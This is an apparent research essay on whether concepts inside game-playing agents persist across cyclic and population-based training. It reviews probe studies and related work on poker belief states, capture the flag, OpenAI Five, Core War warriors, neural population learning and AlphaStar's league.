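An agent could keep one internal variable for the probability of a bluff and compare it with the size of the pot. When the opponent changed, the agent would have to relearn only how likely a bet is to be a bluff, and its decisions at all three pot sizes would follow. An agent with a separate rule for each pot size would have to relearn two of its three rules.

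The example also shows the argument's main limit, which is that the method for computing the probability still has to change with the opponent. Only the comparison with the pot depends solely on the rules of the game. The concept could therefore keep its causal role while the weights that compute it continued to change.

Training also may not reward the shared variable for being easy to adjust, because it rewards an agent for winning now, not for being easy to retrain later. In plain self-play, where all the current opponents share one style, an agent with separate rules can win just as often as one with the shared variable. The shared variable might still be easier to learn, because experience with one pot size would improve play at the others, but it would have that advantage even if the opponent never changed.

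### Belief states

Population training gives an agent a stronger reason to keep such variables, because it has to cope with several styles at once. Suppose half of its opponents never bluff and half bet with every card, and the agent can't tell which kind it is facing. Before the opponent acts, each combination of card and style has a probability of 1/4. After a bet, the probabilities are:

| | Strong card | Weak card |
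|---|---|---|
| Never bluffs | 1/3 | 0 |
| Always bets | 1/3 | 1/3 |

These four numbers are a belief state, the probabilities that an ideal observer would give to the hidden facts after seeing the history. A belief state is a sufficient summary of the past, meaning that someone who knows it can predict what comes next as well as someone who remembers the whole history.

If the same opponent bets in four straight hands and never shows a card, the probability that it always bets rises to 16/17. The probability that the latest bet is a bluff rises from 1/3 to 8/17, or about 47%. The agent has adapted to its opponent without any change to its weights. Its rule for updating the belief stays correct as long as the mix of opponents stays the same. In a cyclic game the mix will probably shift as training adds new opponents, but one new opponent changes the mix much less in a large population than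 in plain self-play.

Several theorems connect good play with beliefs like these. The best known comes from Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby's 1970 paper *Every Good Regulator Of A System Must Be A Model Of That System*. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, John Wentworth objects that the theorem doesn't show that a regulator must build a model in the usual sense. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* describes the version Wentworth proved instead. If a regulator with incomplete information maximises its expected utility and avoids unnecessary randomness, its action depends only on its belief state.

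This theorem is about behaviour, so a huge table listing an action for every possible history could satisfy it without containing any variable for the belief. The theorem also fits a fixed opponent better than one who adapts, because in rock-paper-scissors a player stays safe from an adaptive opponent by playing randomly.

*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent able to generalise across multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and gives algorithms for extracting that model from the agent's policy. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to settings with hidden information and chance. But an agent trained to win one game has a narrow range of goals. Its opponents are also part of its environment, so an accurate model has to change when they do.

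### Whether training finds the variables

The best evidence that training can produce belief variables comes from a transformer that Ehrlich and colleagues trained on two interacting automata. Probes recovered its belief about each automaton almost perfectly, and swapping in a different belief moved its predictions about 98% of the way to those matching the new belief.

Ehrlich and colleagues also proved that an observer can keep the two beliefs separate without losing information. The proof assumes that the automata's hidden states start out independent and that the observer sees everything that passes between them. Each automaton's action depends on its own hidden state and on an input the observer has already seen, so each new pair of actions updates the two beliefs separately.

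Separate beliefs about each automaton take fewer numbers to represent than a joint belief. In the main experiment, one automaton had three hidden states. The other had two, and the observer also had to keep track of its last action, which had two possible values. A joint belief covers 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations and takes 11 numbers, because the probabilities add up to one. Separate beliefs take 2 + 3 = 5 numbers. With five automata that pass messages down a line, a joint belief would take 59,048 numbers and separate beliefs only 40. In tests with three, four and five automata, the number of dimensions that accounted for most of the variation in the network's activations was within one of the number needed for separate beliefs.

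The probe scores are less impressive when compared with those of an untrained network. When the researchers swapped the automata's roles, probes reached an R² of at least 0.83 before any training, and training raised this to at least 0.998. The interventions are better evidence that the network uses the beliefs, but they worked only after the researchers fitted a separate set of directions for editing. The probes' own directions sometimes tracked a belief but had little effect on the predictions.

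The interventions also failed in some cases. When one of the automata was of a third type, edits moved the predictions only 74% and 90% of the way to the target in one arrangement. In the other arrangement the figures were 69% and −41%, where the negative figure means that the edit moved the predictions away from the target. Ehrlich and colleagues don't know why. The two beliefs overlapped in the network's activations, but they did in the successful cases too.

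A more serious problem for games is that the separation can break down when the observer sees only part of the exchange. Ehrlich and colleagues call this coarse-graining. In one test they hid the actions of one automaton. An ideal observer's belief then needed about 22 dimensions instead of 8, even though the observer received less information. The trained networks showed the same pattern. They used 27 or 28 dimensions on average, compared with 16 for networks that saw everything, and the difference had the same direction in all ten comparisons. (It appeared only when the researchers counted enough dimensions to cover at least 95% of the variation.)

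Games with hidden cards resemble this harder case, because a player can't see the cards that the opponent is responding to. In the poker table above, a strong card has a probability of 2/3 after a bet, and so does the style that always bets. If card and style were independent, the probability of facing a player who never bluffs and holds a weak card would be 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. The correct probability is zero, because that player would not have bet. An accurate agent therefore has to represent card and style together. A linear probe could still recover the probability of a strong card by adding two of the four joint probabilities. But an experimenter who changed that probability and left the belief about style alone could create a combination of beliefs that no history of play would produce.

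Because the automata never learn, these results apply most directly to an agent that faces a fixed mix of opponents. They don't show whether the belief variables would persist if the opponents changed their rules during training.

### Whether people can name the variables

Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, from *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis project intro*, offers a reason to expect readable concepts. It combines three claims:

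- Only a small part of the information about a system matters for predicting things far away from it.
- The summaries that contain this information are the concepts people ordinarily use.
- Many kinds of learners will arrive at roughly the same summaries.

A gear, for example, contains a vast number of atoms, but predicting the rest of the gearbox requires only the gear's angle of rotation.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, proved a related result about when one learner's variable can be recovered from another's. Suppose an opponent plays rock 60% of the time throughout a match of 1,000 rounds, choosing each move independently. The opponent's style then meets two conditions, at least approximately:

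- Mediation: to someone who knows the style, the first 500 rounds reveal nothing more about the last 500.
- Redundancy: either half of the match is enough to estimate the style, usually to within a few percentage points.

A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. If two learners make the same predictions about both halves, and each has variables that fully explain the connection between the halves, then any natural latent of one learner is a function of the other's variables.

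The two learners can be two checkpoints of the same agent. The theorem then gives some support to decodable persistence, but not to representational persistence, because the function can differ between checkpoints. The function may also be too complicated for a linear probe. Agreement about predictions is the harder condition to meet in a cyclic game, because a checkpoint trained against rock-heavy opponents and one trained against paper-heavy opponents will expect different moves. The theorem covers only the observations on which they still agree, which should include those that the rules determine.

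The essay *Abstractions are not Natural* takes the opposite view, that learners share concepts mainly because the learners are alike. A system with a black-and-white camera won't form the concept of blue. Goals matter too. On a grid of 36 pixels, a player who scores for black pixels in the top half and white ones in the bottom half needs the concept of a half. A player with the same senses and memory who scores for a white rim and a black centre needs different concepts.

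This objection is weaker within a single training run, where the agent's inputs, network and goal stay the same and only its opponents change. A reader of the essay also pointed out in a comment that if both players shared one grid, each would have to predict the other and so would learn the other's concepts. By the same logic, an agent in a cyclic game has a reason to keep concepts its opponents use, even when its own current strategy doesn't need them.

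But similar checkpoints can share concepts that people don't have. In a reply to the essay, Wentworth argues that highly capable systems should converge because other ways of reasoning accurately take far more computation or data. He adds that narrower systems may use only some of the natural concepts, and on this view so may a game-playing agent, which is narrow. *The natural abstraction hypothesis implications and evidence* separates the claim that there is one best set of concepts from the weaker claim that there is a limited stock of useful ones. If only the weaker claim is true, an agent and a person could both use useful concepts but not the same ones.

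Even people can misunderstand each other's concepts. A comment on Wentworth's project introduction describes traditional Polynesian navigators, who sail between two islands by following the position of a third against the stars. Some anthropologists thought the third island was an emergency refuge, although it is sometimes imaginary.

A more cautious proposal from 2026, the convergent abstraction hypothesis, compares shared concepts to the similar shapes of sharks and dolphins. It holds that learners in similar environments and under similar pressures develop similar concepts, but that a change in architecture or training can make those concepts diverge again. The agreement can also be shallow. Image classifiers recognise ordinary photographs much as people do, yet a barely visible change can make a classifier label an apple as a toaster.

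Opponents in games constantly put pressure on an agent's concepts, because they benefit from any position where a concept gives the wrong answer. A probe for king safety might match human labels on ordinary chess positions but fail on those a new opponent aims for. Researchers should therefore test probes on positions from many opponents, including opponents the agent met later in training.

The claim that people can name the variables is most likely to hold for state concepts, because the game's designers had to name cards, pieces and flags to write the rules. That reason does not extend to the variables an agent uses to judge a position, and McGrath and colleagues could not explain most of the components they found in AlphaZero's later layers.

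### Where the two arguments disagree

Both arguments predict that state concepts will last if every strategy uses them. Both also allow the value of a move, and the rule for computing a belief, to change with the opponent. Their predictions differ in other respects:

| Kind of concept | If cycles cause drift | If shifting opponents favour persistence |
|---|---|---|
| State | A concept that helps against only some opponents fades and returns with the cycle. | The concept lasts if training keeps including those opponents. |
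| Belief | Relearning the calculation also disturbs how the network represents the result, so old probes fail even on relabelled data. | Old probes work once researchers relabel the data for the new opponent. |
| Strategy | Features for an opponent's style fade or change as one style replaces another. | One variable for style lasts, and its value differs between opponents. |
| Evaluative | The features behind a move's value change along with the value. | The value changes, but raising the same variable still makes the move more likely. |

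The arguments also imply different results over several laps of a cycle. If training gradually builds variables that help against every style, an old probe should lose less accuracy during the third lap than during the first. If each new opponent overwrites what the agent learned against the last, the drop in accuracy should stay about the same. Drift can also slow because training is further along, so this test needs a non-cyclic game for comparison.

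The persistence argument predicts less drift in a larger population, because the agent has more reason to keep general variables. But a larger population can also slow the cycling, in which case the drift argument also predicts less drift. To separate the two arguments, researchers would have to vary the number of opponents while keeping the speed of the cycle constant.

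## Evidence from populations of agents

If meeting many opponents encourages lasting concepts, agents that train in a large population should have them. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018), a version of which appeared in *Science* in 2019, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues trained 30 agents together at capture the flag and examined their networks at several points in training. The study is still unusual because it tracked both the agents' tactics and their internal knowledge through the same training run.

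### What the capture-the-flag agents knew

The game is a version of *Quake III Arena*, a first-person shooter. Two teams of two play for five minutes on a randomly generated map. A player scores by carrying the other team's flag home while their own team's flag is safe there. Tagged players drop any flag they are carrying and are sent back to base. The agents saw only the pixels on the screen and their game points. They played with others of similar skill, and occasionally a weaker agent copied the network of a stronger one. Training lasted about 450,000 games.

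Jaderberg and colleagues tested what information about the game an agent's internal state contained. They wrote 40 yes-or-no questions, such as "Do I have the flag?", and applied each to five moments, from 20 frames in the past to 20 frames in the future, which gave 200 features. For each feature, they fitted a linear probe (a logistic regression) to predict the answer from the agent's internal state in 4.5 million game situations. They did this at several stages of training, and on an untrained network for comparison.

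One feature was whether both flags were stray, meaning dropped away from their bases. The probe's AUC was 91% for the population-trained agent and 70% for an agent trained by self-play. This fits the argument for persistence, but training in a population may not have caused the difference. The population-trained agent also had a more elaborate memory and evolved its own internal rewards, while the self-play agent had a simpler network and used the game's standard points. A fairer comparison would give both agents the same network and rewards.

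The agent learned roughly in order about its own base, then about the opponents' base and picking up the flag. It generally learned immediately useful facts about flags before it learned about tagging or its teammate's situation. Nobody trained the agent to answer any of the questions.

The concept "my teammate has the flag" became easier for a person to read during training. After 45,000 games, a probe could decode it, but the information was spread across many units. By about 200,000 games, a single neuron was active when the teammate held the flag and inactive otherwise.

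Jaderberg and colleagues trained new probes at each stage and did not test old ones on later networks, so their results are evidence only of decodable persistence. A probe trained at 45,000 games might have failed on the agent's network at 200,000 games, either because the encoding had changed or because the agent had copied another agent's network.

The evidence for single neurons also calls for some caution because the test for selectivity is less demanding for rare events. A neuron counted as highly selective if a simple threshold on its activity predicted a feature with more than 97% accuracy. If a teammate held the flag 5% of the time, always answering "no" would be right 95% of the time. By this test, the population-trained agent had four highly selective neurons and the self-play agent had two.

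### Tactics that came and went

Jaderberg and colleagues also cut recorded games into two-second pieces and clustered them into 32 types of behaviour. Early in training, agents began waiting in the opponents' base for the opponents' flag to reappear. Following a teammate who was carrying the flag became very common midway through training, then mostly disappeared. Defending the home base became common again towards the end.

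The agent apparently kept a neuron for "my teammate has the flag" after it had mostly stopped following teammates who had it. If the argument for drift is right, features should fade when they stop helping, but this one probably kept helping. A team can score only if its own flag is at home, so home defence becomes more valuable when a teammate has the opponents' flag. The neuron's survival is therefore compatible with both arguments.

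The recorded games were against the same scripted opponents at every stage, so the changes in tactics reflect changes in the agent rather than in its opponents. But the recordings could miss tactics the agent used only against stronger players.

It is also unclear why the tactics changed. They may have changed because the agents' internal rewards evolved during training. The reward for picking up the flag shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for the opposing team capturing the flag doubled. Jaderberg and colleagues note that home defence returned as this penalty grew. Rising skill could also explain the changes, if following a teammate works well for mediocre players but poorly for experts.

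Nobody measured how cyclic the agents' strategies were. Jaderberg and colleagues reported skill as Elo ratings rather than as a table of results between checkpoints, so a cycle would not have been visible.

The places the agent recalled from memory also shifted considerably, until it mostly recalled the entrances to the two bases. Its mix of behaviours was most like that of human players after 200,000 games and less like it by the end. The features in the probe study all had human names, so a network can contain concepts that people recognise even while its play becomes less human.

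### Similar changes without obvious cycles

A pattern of play can disappear and return in a game with few cycles. In *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football*, Liu, Lever and colleagues (2021) trained three separate populations of 16 simulated players to play two-a-side football. They measured how often exactly one member of a team was within two metres of the ball. This frequency fell during the first day of training, as both teammates learned to chase the ball, and later rose above 85% as they learned to spread out.

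Liu, Marris and colleagues (2022) found in *NeuPL* that strategies mostly formed a ranking in a version of the same game with simpler bodies. The late return of home defence in capture the flag is therefore weak evidence of a strategic cycle.

In the humanoid football study, the researchers also tested which objects influenced a player's actions by moving one object on the pitch and measuring how much the player's action probabilities changed. After about five hours of training, moving the ball had 40 times as much effect as moving the teammate and 700 times as much as moving an opponent. By the end of the six-week run, the ball had less than five times the teammate's effect, and its effect relative to the opponents' had also fallen greatly.

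The network received the other players' positions as input from the start, so a probe might have decoded them at every checkpoint and missed this change. But to test causal persistence, researchers would have to change the network's internal representation of a player's position rather than the position itself.

Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019), in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, trained small networks to predict coming events from the memory of OpenAI's Dota 2 agent at different points in its training. The agent trained against its current and past versions. Predictions of its own team's objectives, such as destroying a tower, were best after about 10,000 versions of the agent. Predictions of the enemy's objectives kept improving until the end, at 56,000 versions.

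This suggests that information about the agent's own plans settled sooner than information about its opponents' plans. However, the tests used self-play games, so the opponents may simply have become more predictable as the agent's play became more consistent. The small networks were also non-linear, so they may have done some of the computation themselves.

The agent's network represented each action as a vector, and Raiman and colleagues tracked pairs of actions that they knew had similar uses. At the start, the vectors in these pairs were no more alike than those in other pairs, with a cosine similarity of about 0.03. They became clearly more alike within about 5,000 steps, and their similarity levelled off around 30,000. Such similarities can persist even if the individual vectors change, because rotating all the vectors together leaves every cosine unchanged.

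Raiman and colleagues also replayed a match against the human world champions through successive versions of a second agent, trained from scratch. As training progressed, its estimates of the chance of winning gradually approached those of the agent that had played the match. This is rare evidence about an evaluative concept, and it suggests that separate training runs tend to agree. But it comes from a single match, and the two agents had very similar designs.

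### Behaviour that converges while code does not

Unlike these studies, *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) compared higher and lower levels of cycling, although its agents are short programs rather than neural networks. The programs, called warriors, play Core War, a 1984 game in which they share one block of computer memory and try to make each other crash.

Kumar and colleagues did 96 runs, each starting with a different human-written warrior. In every round, a language model proposes new warriors and edits to existing ones, and a search procedure keeps the best example of each type of behaviour. The aim is to beat the champions of the last K rounds, which stay unchanged.

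With a history length of K = 1, a new champion has to beat only its predecessor, much as in plain self-play. With K = 10, it has to beat the whole history. There were 77% fewer three-way cycles among the champions with K = 10 than with K = 1, so changing the history length changes the amount of cycling without changing the game. A study of concepts could use this, but it would have to account for the extra opponents that a longer history brings.

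Facing more opponents made the warriors more general. Over successive rounds of the full method, champions beat or tied a growing share of 317 human-written warriors they had not trained against. In a separate test, warriors evolved against a single fixed opponent beat or tied only about 28% of human-written warriors on average.

Kumar and colleagues also found that champions from different runs behaved more alike in later rounds, as measured by each champion's profile of scores against all 317 warriors. The effect is weak and visible only across many runs, and the fitted curve implies that full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. Within each run, the profile also changed less from one round to the next, partly because one more opponent matters less when the history is already long.

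The code did not converge across runs. The researchers used a language model to turn each program's text into a vector, and these vectors varied as much between runs at the end as at the beginning. *Digital Red Queen*, Sakana AI's web summary of the work, compares this to birds and bats, which evolved wings separately.

The code measure may exaggerate the differences between programs, because its vectors can depend on comments and wording as well as on how a program works. The programs did have something in common, since a linear probe on the vectors partly predicted how general a warrior was (R² of 0.46).

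If neural networks behave the same way, population training could lead separate agents to similar play while each encodes its concepts differently. The evidence from Core War is only suggestive, because a warrior has no activations to probe.

### A whole cycle inside one network

Population training usually stores each strategy in a separate network, as in the league of agents behind AlphaStar. Neural population learning, which Liu, Marris and colleagues introduced, stores all the strategies in one network. The network receives the usual game observations plus the probability of facing each member of the population, and it learns the best response to that mixture of opponents.

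In rock-paper-scissors, the population grows in the usual order, from rock to paper to scissors, but a single set of weights produces all three strategies, and an extra input determines which one.

In the experiments, plain self-play went round the cycle indefinitely, while the shared network settled on the three pure strategies as separate members. This matters for concepts because an agent in plain self-play responds to a new opponent by changing its weights, whereas a trained shared network only needs a different input. Its strategy can therefore go round a full cycle while the features that represent the game stay the same. Zhang and colleagues describe a successor, Simplex-NeuPL, that also trains on randomly drawn mixtures of opponents to make the network more robust.

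Liu, Marris and colleagues tested whether the shared parts of the network were useful against new opponents. They used running-with-scissors, a game in which players move around a grid collecting rocks, papers and scissors. Each player sees only a small area ahead and has to guess what the opponent is collecting. At the end, the players compare their collections under the usual rules of rock-paper-scissors.

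The researchers copied the observation encoder and the memory from the shared network at various stages of training into new agents, then trained each agent to beat a fixed mixture of opponents. An agent that started from random weights learned to beat a mixture of the first two members of the population, but more slowly than agents with the transferred parts. Against mixtures of the first four or seven members, it failed even after long training, while agents with the transferred parts learned to win.

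So a network can learn things from early, weak opponents that remain useful against later, stronger ones. This is probably the most direct support in these studies for the argument that varied opponents favour lasting concepts. But without probes, it's hard to know what the transferred parts contained. They may have represented the opponent's intentions, or only helped the agent recognise objects and remember where they were. Transferring parts from an agent that had learned to collect items without any opponent would help separate these explanations.

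A second comparison suggests that the order of training matters. Liu, Marris and colleagues trained another population one member at a time, starting each new member from its predecessor's weights. This population was as easy to exploit as one whose members all started from scratch. They suggest that its networks never developed features that could support many different strategies. This would be expected if each new opponent overwrites what the agent learned from the last. However, they measured only how well the populations played.

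### Describing a strategy with a list of numbers

Tracking strategy concepts across a population requires a compact description of how each agent plays. *Towards Learning Representations of Policies in Two-Player Zero-Sum Imperfect-Information Games* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways to turn a poker agent into a list of numbers. The methods were tested in Kuhn poker, which has 12 distinct decision situations, and Leduc poker, which has 936.

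In the simplest test, a linear predictor used the numbers to estimate an agent's average winnings against an opponent who plays at random. The table gives the reduction in squared error compared with always guessing the average. A negative figure means the predictor did worse than this baseline.

| Where the numbers come from | Kuhn poker | Leduc poker |
|---|---|---|
| The network's raw weights | −17% | −10% |
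| A compressed version of the weights | 0% | 0% |
| Weights compressed so as to preserve behaviour | 0% | 0% |
| Neural population learning | 6% | 15% |
| Game records, encoded to tell players apart | 71% | 28% |
| Game records, encoded to predict actions and tell players apart | 72% | 32% |
| A full list of the agent's action probabilities | 72% | 22% |

The figures for neural population learning come from a different set of agents, so they aren't directly comparable with the rest.

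Records of play were far more useful than weights, which makes sense because many different weights can produce the same play. But most of the agents were untrained networks with random weights. Successive checkpoints of one agent have much more in common, so their weights may be easier to compare.

The better encoders did less well on harder problems. In Leduc poker, the encoder that learned to tell players apart reduced the predictor's error in estimating the result between two given agents by only 9%. In Kuhn poker, its improvement over guessing in the simplest test fell from 71% to 20% when the agents had trained against one another.

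In Leduc poker, a classifier that used the same encoder's output picked the right agent out of 500 about 58% of the time, compared with 0.2% by chance. It also sorted agents into five levels of aggression, based on how often they bet, with 56% accuracy, compared with 20% by chance.

Recognising an opponent did little to help beat it. Wang, Yang and colleagues used the encodings to choose a counter-strategy from a library of 450. In Leduc poker, the chosen strategies earned 0.935 on average, compared with 0.923 for the single strategy that did best against the whole library. The difference was not statistically significant, and perfect choices would have earned 1.899. A familiar label such as "aggressive" can therefore be accurate without being much use in deciding how to play.

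The results from these encoders show that an agent's style of play can be recovered from its games, but not that the agent represents its own style or its opponent's while playing.

### Strategies that people can read

Another approach avoids probes by making each strategy a program. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts with one program. In each round, the method computes the equilibrium mixture of the current population, and a language model writes a new program to beat it. In most versions, the model also revises the program based on how well it performed.

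In matches of 1,000 rounds of rock-paper-scissors, the best program runs 32 predictors of the opponent's next move and gives each one a vote equal to the fifth power of its recent score. A predictor with a score of 2 therefore gets a vote 32 times as large as one with a score of 1, which lets the program commit quickly to whichever predictors are working. The program also estimates how the opponent is predicting the program's moves, and plays against that prediction. Against 43 programs from past international competitions, its results would have placed it between second and third.

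In 100-hand matches of Leduc poker, the best program estimates the chance that the opponent folds to a raise and the chance that its own hand wins if the players show their cards. It combines these estimates to decide whether raising is worthwhile.

For example, suppose the pot holds four chips, a raise costs two, and the program's weak hand would win 10% of the time if the opponent called. If the opponent folds, the program gains four chips. If the opponent calls, it loses 1.2 chips on average (0.1 × 6 − 0.9 × 2). Bluffing is therefore better than giving up the hand if the opponent folds more than about 23% of the time.

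Against an opponent who always calls, the program learns that the chance of folding is close to zero, so it stops bluffing and raises only with strong hands. Against one who folds whenever possible, it bluffs constantly. The program uses the same variable for the opponent's chance of folding in the same way in both cases, and only the value changes. The persistence argument predicts this kind of lasting variable, and a person can find it by reading the code.

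However, its presence may have little to do with the opponents. The language model was presumably trained on a great deal of human writing about poker before it wrote the program, and Hennes and colleagues acknowledge that its training data probably included strategies for rock-paper-scissors. A neural network that learns poker only by playing has no such source of human concepts.

Readable code can still be hard to understand. Hennes and colleagues judged the programs by reading them themselves and did not test whether other people could predict what a program would do. Kumar and colleagues warn that the comments in their warriors can also be wrong.

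Each round also produces a new program, but Hennes and colleagues did not check whether the same variables reappear from one round to the next. Checking this would be fairly easy, since comparing two programs is much simpler than matching features between two networks. The method may not work in games as large as StarCraft, where a description of the situation and the opponents' strategies might not fit into a language model's input.

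## Evidence from StarCraft

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, construct buildings and train armies, and a player loses when all their buildings are gone. Each player chooses one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), which have different units. Players see only the parts of the map near their own units, so they must scout by sending units out to discover what the opponent is preparing.

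DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) compares three Protoss units to rock, paper and scissors. Immortals do extra damage to armoured units, so they beat Stalkers. Stalkers can shoot aircraft, so they usually beat small groups of Void Rays, which fly. Immortals can't shoot aircraft, so they lose to Void Rays. A build (a plan for what to construct and in what order) that relies on one of these units therefore has a counter. The cycle is only approximate, because real armies mix units, and army size and unit control also matter.

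### How the league works

Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe how they trained AlphaStar in a league designed to cope with such cycles. Twelve agents learned at the same time, four for each race. All of them started from networks that had learned to imitate human players. From time to time each agent added a frozen copy of itself to the league as a permanent opponent. The agents had three different roles:

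- Main agents, one per race, learn to beat everyone. They play 35% of their games against the current main agents and 50% against all saved players. The other 15% are against past main exploiters and saved main agents that they can no longer beat. They never restart.
- Main exploiters, one per race, look for weaknesses in the main agents. An exploiter saves a copy when it beats all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or after four billion steps. It then restarts from the imitation network.
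- League exploiters, two per race, look for strategies that beat the whole league. They save a copy when they beat every saved player in more than 70% of games, or after two billion steps. They then have a 25% chance of restarting.

Agents don't choose saved opponents evenly. If an agent beats an opponent with probability x, the usual rule gives that opponent a weight of (1 − x)ᵖ, where a larger p concentrates practice on the hardest opponents. Main exploiters and struggling main agents use x(1 − x) instead, which favours opponents of similar strength. Here is an example with three opponents and p = 2:

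| Agent's win rate against the opponent | Even choice | Hardest first | Similar strength first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 33% | 1% | 18% |
| 50% | 33% | 28% | 50% |
| 20% | 33% | 71% | 32% |

Under the hardest-first rule, the agent stops practising against an old strategy once it always wins, and resumes if it starts losing again. The league could therefore preserve the ability to beat early attacks while the network repeatedly loses and relearns the features it uses to recognise them.

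Training agents in a league doesn't guarantee varied strategies. *TStarBot-X* (2020) describes a smaller league modelled on AlphaStar's, with one main agent and four exploiters. The league's performance improved consistently, but its strategies had very limited diversity.

### What changed over 44 days

AlphaStar's league produced almost 900 saved players in 44 days, and the main agents improved steadily. Vinyals and colleagues computed the equilibrium mixture of all saved players at each point in training and found that recent players had most of the weight. Player 40, for example, was in the mixture from its creation on day 20 until newer players completely dominated it five days later. Vinyals and colleagues conclude that there was little forgetting or cycling.

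Cycles were much more common when exploiters were involved. The league contained about 3,000,000 three-way cycles with at least one exploiter and about 200 among main agents alone, counting only cycles in which each player beats the next at least 70% of the time. These counts exaggerate the difference because far more groups of three include an exploiter. At the reported training speed, each main agent would have saved about 95 copies, so main agents would make up roughly 285 of the 900 players. On that estimate, about one in 40 groups with an exploiter forms a cycle, compared with one in 19,000 groups of main agents. The difference is still huge, although the 70% threshold would miss any cycle of narrower wins.

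The main agents therefore faced opponents whose strategies cycled, but did not cycle much themselves. This makes the league better suited to studying how varied opponents affect an agent's concepts than to studying an agent whose own strategy cycles.

Vinyals and colleagues tracked the average number of each unit that the Protoss agents built, and found that exploiters moved rapidly between different combinations while main agents did not. In January 2019, DeepMind had described larger shifts in a preliminary version of the league. Early on, agents favoured risky surprise attacks with Photon Cannons (defensive turrets) or Dark Templar (invisible soldiers). Later agents abandoned these and tried other approaches, such as training extra workers to strengthen their economy. But average unit counts can change because an agent has learned a new plan or because it uses its old plans in different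 proportions, so the counts alone can't show whether it has formed a new strategy concept.

The main exploiters' performance fell over time, which Vinyals and colleagues interpret as a sign that the main agents were becoming more robust. In *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023) suggest that the exploiters instead became worse at finding weaknesses. They saw this happen gradually when they rebuilt AlphaStar's league, perhaps because exploiters that start from the imitation network rarely find a way to beat a strong agent.

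AlphaStar's games against people support this explanation. Huang and colleagues point out that Grandmasters, players in the game's highest division, easily beat it with uncommon strategies such as the cannon rush, in which a player builds Photon Cannons beside the opponent's base. Vinyals and colleagues had tested the main agents against 17 held-out strategies, including a cannon rush, and the agents' results against the whole set improved during training. Evidently, doing better against an agent's version of a strategy doesn't guarantee a good response to a person's version.

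### Equal strength, unequal memory

Vinyals and colleagues compared four ways of choosing opponents in a smaller experiment with only Protoss main agents on a single map. They measured each agent's Elo rating against a fixed set of test agents. They also measured each agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

| Training opponents | Elo | Lowest win rate against past versions |
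|---|---|---|
| Current self only | 1,519 | 46% |
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, hardest first | 1,273 | 70% |
| Half current self, half hardest first | 1,540 | 71% |

By the paper's rating formula, a 21-point gap means the mixed method would beat plain self-play only about 51% of the time. The rating gap doesn't show how differently the two agents performed against their own past versions. The self-play agent typically had a past version that it beat in only 46% of games, while the mixed agent beat even its most difficult past version in 71%.

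The self-play agent only partly forgot how to beat its past versions. If an agent had gone all the way around a rock-paper-scissors cycle, its lowest win rate against a past version would be close to zero. The published figure doesn't show whether the version it did worst against was old or recent.

These two agents would suit a study of concepts because they share a game, a network design and almost the same average strength, but differ in how much they forget. Researchers could probe both at every checkpoint for a concept such as "the opponent is preparing an air attack". The comparison would be imperfect, because the agents also differ in the variety of opponents they met.

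### The human anchor

Before any agent entered the league, Vinyals and colleagues trained its network to predict human actions in 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. They then refined it on 16,000 wins by much stronger players. They also kept the agents close to human play in two other ways.

The learning rule penalised an agent whenever its action probabilities differed from those of the imitation network. The main agents also sometimes received a summary of a human strategy, called z, as input. The summary listed the first 20 buildings and units a human player made, and recorded which units, buildings, effects and upgrades appeared during that player's game. An agent earned extra reward for following z. For build orders, the reward depended on the edit distance, which is the number of changes needed to turn one list into another. If z began with Pylon, Gateway, Stalker and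 the agent made Pylon, Gateway, Immortal, the distance would be one.

A further comparison shows how much the agents depended on this help:

| Use of human data | Elo |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from imitation | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty for leaving human play | 1,400 |
| The same, with the penalty and z | 1,540 |

The agent without human data was weaker than the game's own "very easy" opponent, which scored 418. When training started from imitation of human play, reinforcement learning added only 84 points. Most of the improvement came from keeping the agent close to human play throughout training. DeepMind explains that an agent otherwise concentrates on strategies that are easy to improve. Other strategies then seem worse and worse because the agent has stopped practising them.

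### Learned or supplied?

People can describe AlphaStar's strategies in ordinary StarCraft terms, and the agents arguably learned some of them for themselves. Imitation alone placed AlphaStar above 84% of ranked human players, and league training raised it above 99.8%. It played those games without z, so nobody told it which build to use. It also developed habits that experts did not share. *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration*, a report on the preliminary version's matches, lists excess workers and very large numbers of Disruptors (a Protoss unit that can also damage its own side) among choices professionals would question. Diego Schwimer, a professional player, described the later version's strategies and style as entirely its own.

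But these are judgements about behaviour, made in terms that come from the game's designers and players. An observer can say that an agent "makes too many workers" even if no variable inside its network corresponds to excess. The agents also started with readable strategies from human data, and the penalty and z discouraged them from losing these. There is good evidence that AlphaStar found strong new ways to play, but only weak evidence that self-play produces human-legible concepts, because the agent that had no human data barely learned to play.

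The anchor would also complicate any study of persistence. A main agent has to follow many human builds on request throughout training, so training favors keeping the corresponding strategy concepts even if no opponent makes them useful. The restarts cause a similar problem. If a probe trained on one main exploiter worked on the next, that could be because both began from the same imitation network.

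### What researchers have looked at since

Vinyals and colleagues report their agents' strategies and performance, but they did not probe any network for concepts. DeepMind's January article includes an animation of the network's activations during a match, but doesn't link them to named concepts. No study published since then appears to have probed a full-game agent for concepts across checkpoints.

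Anyone probing AlphaStar for beliefs about hidden enemy units will have to choose the right part of the network. During training, the part that estimates its chance of winning also received the opponent's observations, which raised AlphaStar's average win rate in one test from 22% to 82%. A probe on that part could detect hidden units simply because they were in the input. The part that chooses actions never receives this information, so a successful probe there would be better evidence of a belief.

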